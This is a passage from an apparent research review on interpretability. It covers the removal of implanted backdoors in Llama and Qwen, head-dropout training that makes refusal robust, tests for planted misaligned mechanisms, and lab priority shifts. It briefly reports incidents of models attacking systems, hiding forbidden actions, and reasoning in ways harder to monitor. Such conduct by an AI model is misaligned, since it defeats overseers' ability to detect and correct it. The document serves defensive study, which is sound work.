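For a practical repair, they used the probe again to choose the 700 training examples on which the refusal score fell furthest, then fine-tuned two models on them. Harmful answers fell to between 3% and 6%, compared with 1% to 2.5% after training on the full set of about 40,000 examples. The smaller set also did slightly less damage to scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. This repair did not require identifying the right heads.

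### Removing an implanted backdoor

Removing a behaviour for good requires finding the parts that could produce it together. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to do this with backdoors, hidden rules that make a model misbehave when its input contains a chosen trigger. They implanted three kinds in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, then searched for the units responsible. Each unit was one output of a weight matrix in an attention or MLP layer.

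The search learns two sets of on-off switches, called masks. One selects a cleaned model that should ignore the trigger, and the other selects a small circuit that should reproduce the backdoor on its own:

loss = error of cleaned model + error of backdoor circuit + λ × size penalty

The size penalty favors a small backdoor circuit, a nearly complete cleaned model, and little overlap between them. Each switch is either on or off, so gradient descent can't optimize it directly. Training therefore treats the switches as continuous values when calculating gradients, but keeps them on or off when the model runs.

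| Backdoor | Model | Units removed | Success rate before and after | Success rate on other datasets, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse harmless requests | Llama | 0.42% | 100%, 0% | 100%, 0.4% |
| Give harmful answers | Llama | 0.13% | 90.6%, 5.5% | 96.1%, 5.5% |
| Misclassify news | Llama | 0.14% | 100%, 15.2% | 100%, 30.1% |
| Refuse harmless requests | Qwen | 0.18% | 98.8%, 1.2% | 99.6%, 5.5% |
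| Give harmful answers | Qwen | 0.13% | 85.6%, 6.3% | 89.5%, 6.3% |
| Misclassify news | Qwen | 0.08% | 100%, 10.9% | 100%, 6.6% |

The paper's abstract gives the result in the first row, the best of the six. In the worst case, the trigger still worked 30.1% of the time on a different dataset. The removals did little harm to general abilities. In the first row, Llama's score on the GSM8k mathematics test fell from 72.5% to 72.0%.

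This kind of search suits redundant mechanisms better than testing units separately. If a backup produced the backdoor behaviour after other units were removed, the cleaned model would still have a high error, which would push training towards removing the backup too. Yu and colleagues did not measure self-repair, so their results don't show how often this happened.

The removal may have disrupted the refusal backdoor without deleting most of the units that can produce it. Yu and colleagues report that the circuit that worked on its own contained 1.7% of Llama's units and 6.8% of Qwen's, and that its overlap with the cleaned model was 1.70% and 6.75%. If all these percentages count the same units, nearly the whole circuit remained in the cleaned model, even though they describe the two as separate. A useful test would be to fine-tune the cleaned model on ordinary text and check whether the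 backdoor returns.

Heads were a less precise unit than smaller components for removing the refusal backdoor from Llama. After 3.61% of the heads were removed, the backdoor still had success rates of 6.6% on the original dataset and 14.4% on another, compared with 0% and 0.4% after removing the smaller components. Removing the heads did not lower the GSM8k score.

The success rate can also be low because the model is broken. When Yu and colleagues trained the masks without the special gradient treatment, the backdoor never worked, but the GSM8k score also fell to zero. Researchers who claim to have removed a behaviour should therefore report how the model's other abilities changed.

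The circuits also helped repair models. Fine-tuning only the backdoor circuit, about 1% of the model's parameters, brought the backdoor's success rate close to zero. Yu and colleagues also protected a circuit involved in safe behaviour while training a model to be more helpful. The model's rate of harmless responses on one test fell from 95.0% to about 94.0%, while a standard form of fine-tuning lowered it to 89.3%.

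The researchers knew each trigger and had examples of the behaviour it caused, but someone searching for an unknown backdoor would have neither. A rule implanted with 1,000 training examples may also be more compact than a mechanism that develops over a model's whole training.

### Training refusal into more heads

Some studies find that refusal depends heavily on a small share of a model's heads. This makes the mechanism easier to study, but damage to a few heads could then weaken refusal. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduces a training method that spreads refusal across more heads.

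During training, the method switches off randomly chosen heads in every attention layer and scales up the rest:

new head output = old head output × *m* / (1 − *p*)

The value *m* is 0 with probability *p* and 1 otherwise. The scaling keeps the average output unchanged. All heads are active after training.

Ordinary training gives the same loss whether one head contributes 4.0 to a margin or four heads contribute 1.0 each. The table uses the loss log(1 + e^(−margin)) to show how switching heads off 20% of the time changes this.

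| Source of the margin | Loss with all heads active | Average loss with head dropout |
|---|---|---|
| One head contributing 4.0 | 0.018 | 0.144 |
| Four heads contributing 1.0 each | 0.018 | 0.032 |

With a single head, the margin falls to zero whenever that head is off. Four heads are all off at once only 0.16% of the time, so training favours spreading the mechanism across several heads.

Huang and colleagues report that the method spread safety behaviour over more heads and made models considerably more robust to attempts to bypass their safeguards, while preserving their general usefulness. The result suggests that dropping whole heads can create redundancy, but not that ordinary dropout caused the self-repair in GPT-2.

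The cost is that single-head ablation may then show no sign of the mechanism. Sparse training has the opposite aim.

For a safeguard, robustness is probably worth this loss. Developers already know that they trained the model to refuse, and they can test its behaviour or read refusal from the residual stream without finding every head involved. The trade-off is worse for unwanted behaviour, because redundancy makes the mechanism harder to find and remove. Dropout acts on every computation that the training data reinforces, so developers who use head dropout should check that it spreads only the behaviour they want across heads.

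### Showing that a mechanism is absent

A failed search is useful only if the search would probably have found the mechanism had it been there. Researchers can estimate this by planting mechanisms in test models and counting how many their method finds. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test of this kind, in which AI agents investigated a model that researchers had deliberately made misaligned. Agents given text descriptions of the model's activations did better than agents without them, and could succeed even without seeing the model's training data.

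Even a perfect record on planted mechanisms leaves considerable uncertainty. If a method finds all *n* planted mechanisms, the highest miss rate still compatible with that record at 95% confidence is:

highest miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 30 mechanisms, this is about 10%, and researchers would need about 300 to bring it below 1%. The calculation also assumes that the planted mechanisms resemble those that might occur naturally. If every planted mechanism depends on a single head, finding them all is little evidence that researchers would find a mechanism with several backup heads.

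A convincing test would therefore include redundant mechanisms. For example, researchers could train some models with head dropout so that several heads learn the unwanted behaviour, then check whether the search still succeeds. Conditional co-ablation could help only once researchers know some of the heads.

Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, says in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that the hope of fully understanding models has not worked out. He doesn't expect interpretability researchers to understand enough of a model's complexity to provide the strong guarantees that some people want.

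A more defensible claim would state which methods the researchers used, how many planted mechanisms those methods found, and which prompts the researchers tested. It would justify less confidence that the mechanism exists, but would not rule it out.

### How two laboratories changed their priorities

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted effort away from trying to explain neural networks completely, but neither gives redundancy among attention heads as a main reason.

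In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced that it now chooses problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which are practical tests with objective results. Nanda and colleagues say that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, while incomplete understanding has already produced useful safety work. They also say that rapid progress in AI has brought new opportunities and challenges. Henry quotes their view that most existing techniques "struggle on today's important behaviours", such as long chains of reasoning and agents acting in complex environments.

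Nanda and colleagues' experience with sparse autoencoders also influenced the decision. They spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged them largely by how accurately the tools rebuilt activations from a few features. They now think practical tests would have taught them more. For example, they had predicted that probes built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The features were still useful for discovering things researchers had not thought to look for.

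Anthropic's change is more recent. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had earlier described the goal as something like an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings, and said recent breakthroughs had convinced him it was achievable. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, that Anthropic's interpretability team now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

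Lindsey gives several reasons related to current models. One is that written reasoning may become a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Another is the need to investigate incidents in which models attacked real systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. These investigations often depend on knowing what the model was representing internally when it acted.

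Lindsey also says that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has been difficult to produce, and that translating activations into text has been easier. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitors for deployed models, but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. Redundancy may be part of what makes a complete account difficult, but Lindsey's reasons are more about what safety work needs than how attention heads behave.

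### The case for detailed circuit work

Nanda and colleagues argue that, at the margin, more researchers should work on practical problems. They do not call for an end to ambitious reverse-engineering, and accept that it might succeed with more time and investment. One critic who replied to their post objected that important scientific discoveries are often impossible to plan around a known use. Another participant answered that most progress comes from gradual improvements, which can substantially reduce risk even without a complete theory of intelligence.

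*The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues that practical interpretability has to compete with simpler methods that do not look inside the model, so the work that survives is work that improves a score, whether or not it improves understanding. It also criticises tools that turn activations into text, because users cannot trace which part of an activation produced a statement, and the text may describe thoughts that the model did not have.

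This second criticism points to a good use for circuit analysis. If a monitor signals that a model is planning to deceive a user, researchers could trace which features produced the signal, test whether changing them alters the model's actions, and check whether other routes lead to the same behaviour. This would require more detail than the monitor provides, but not an explanation of the whole model.

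Removing a mechanism requires the same kind of detail. To find a later head that recomputes the deleted signal, researchers need to know how information moves through the model, at least for the behaviour in question.

Commercial interest in interpretability extends beyond these two laboratories. OpenAI has discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, an AI interpretability start-up, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (November 2026). The talks do not show that OpenAI favours circuits over other methods.

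Detailed circuit work is easiest to justify for a few mechanisms where a mistake would do serious harm, such as a suspected backdoor. Researchers can start from a signal that a monitor has already found, which gives them a specific behaviour to trace. They can then remove the likely components together, search again for backups, and test the model on new prompts and after further training.
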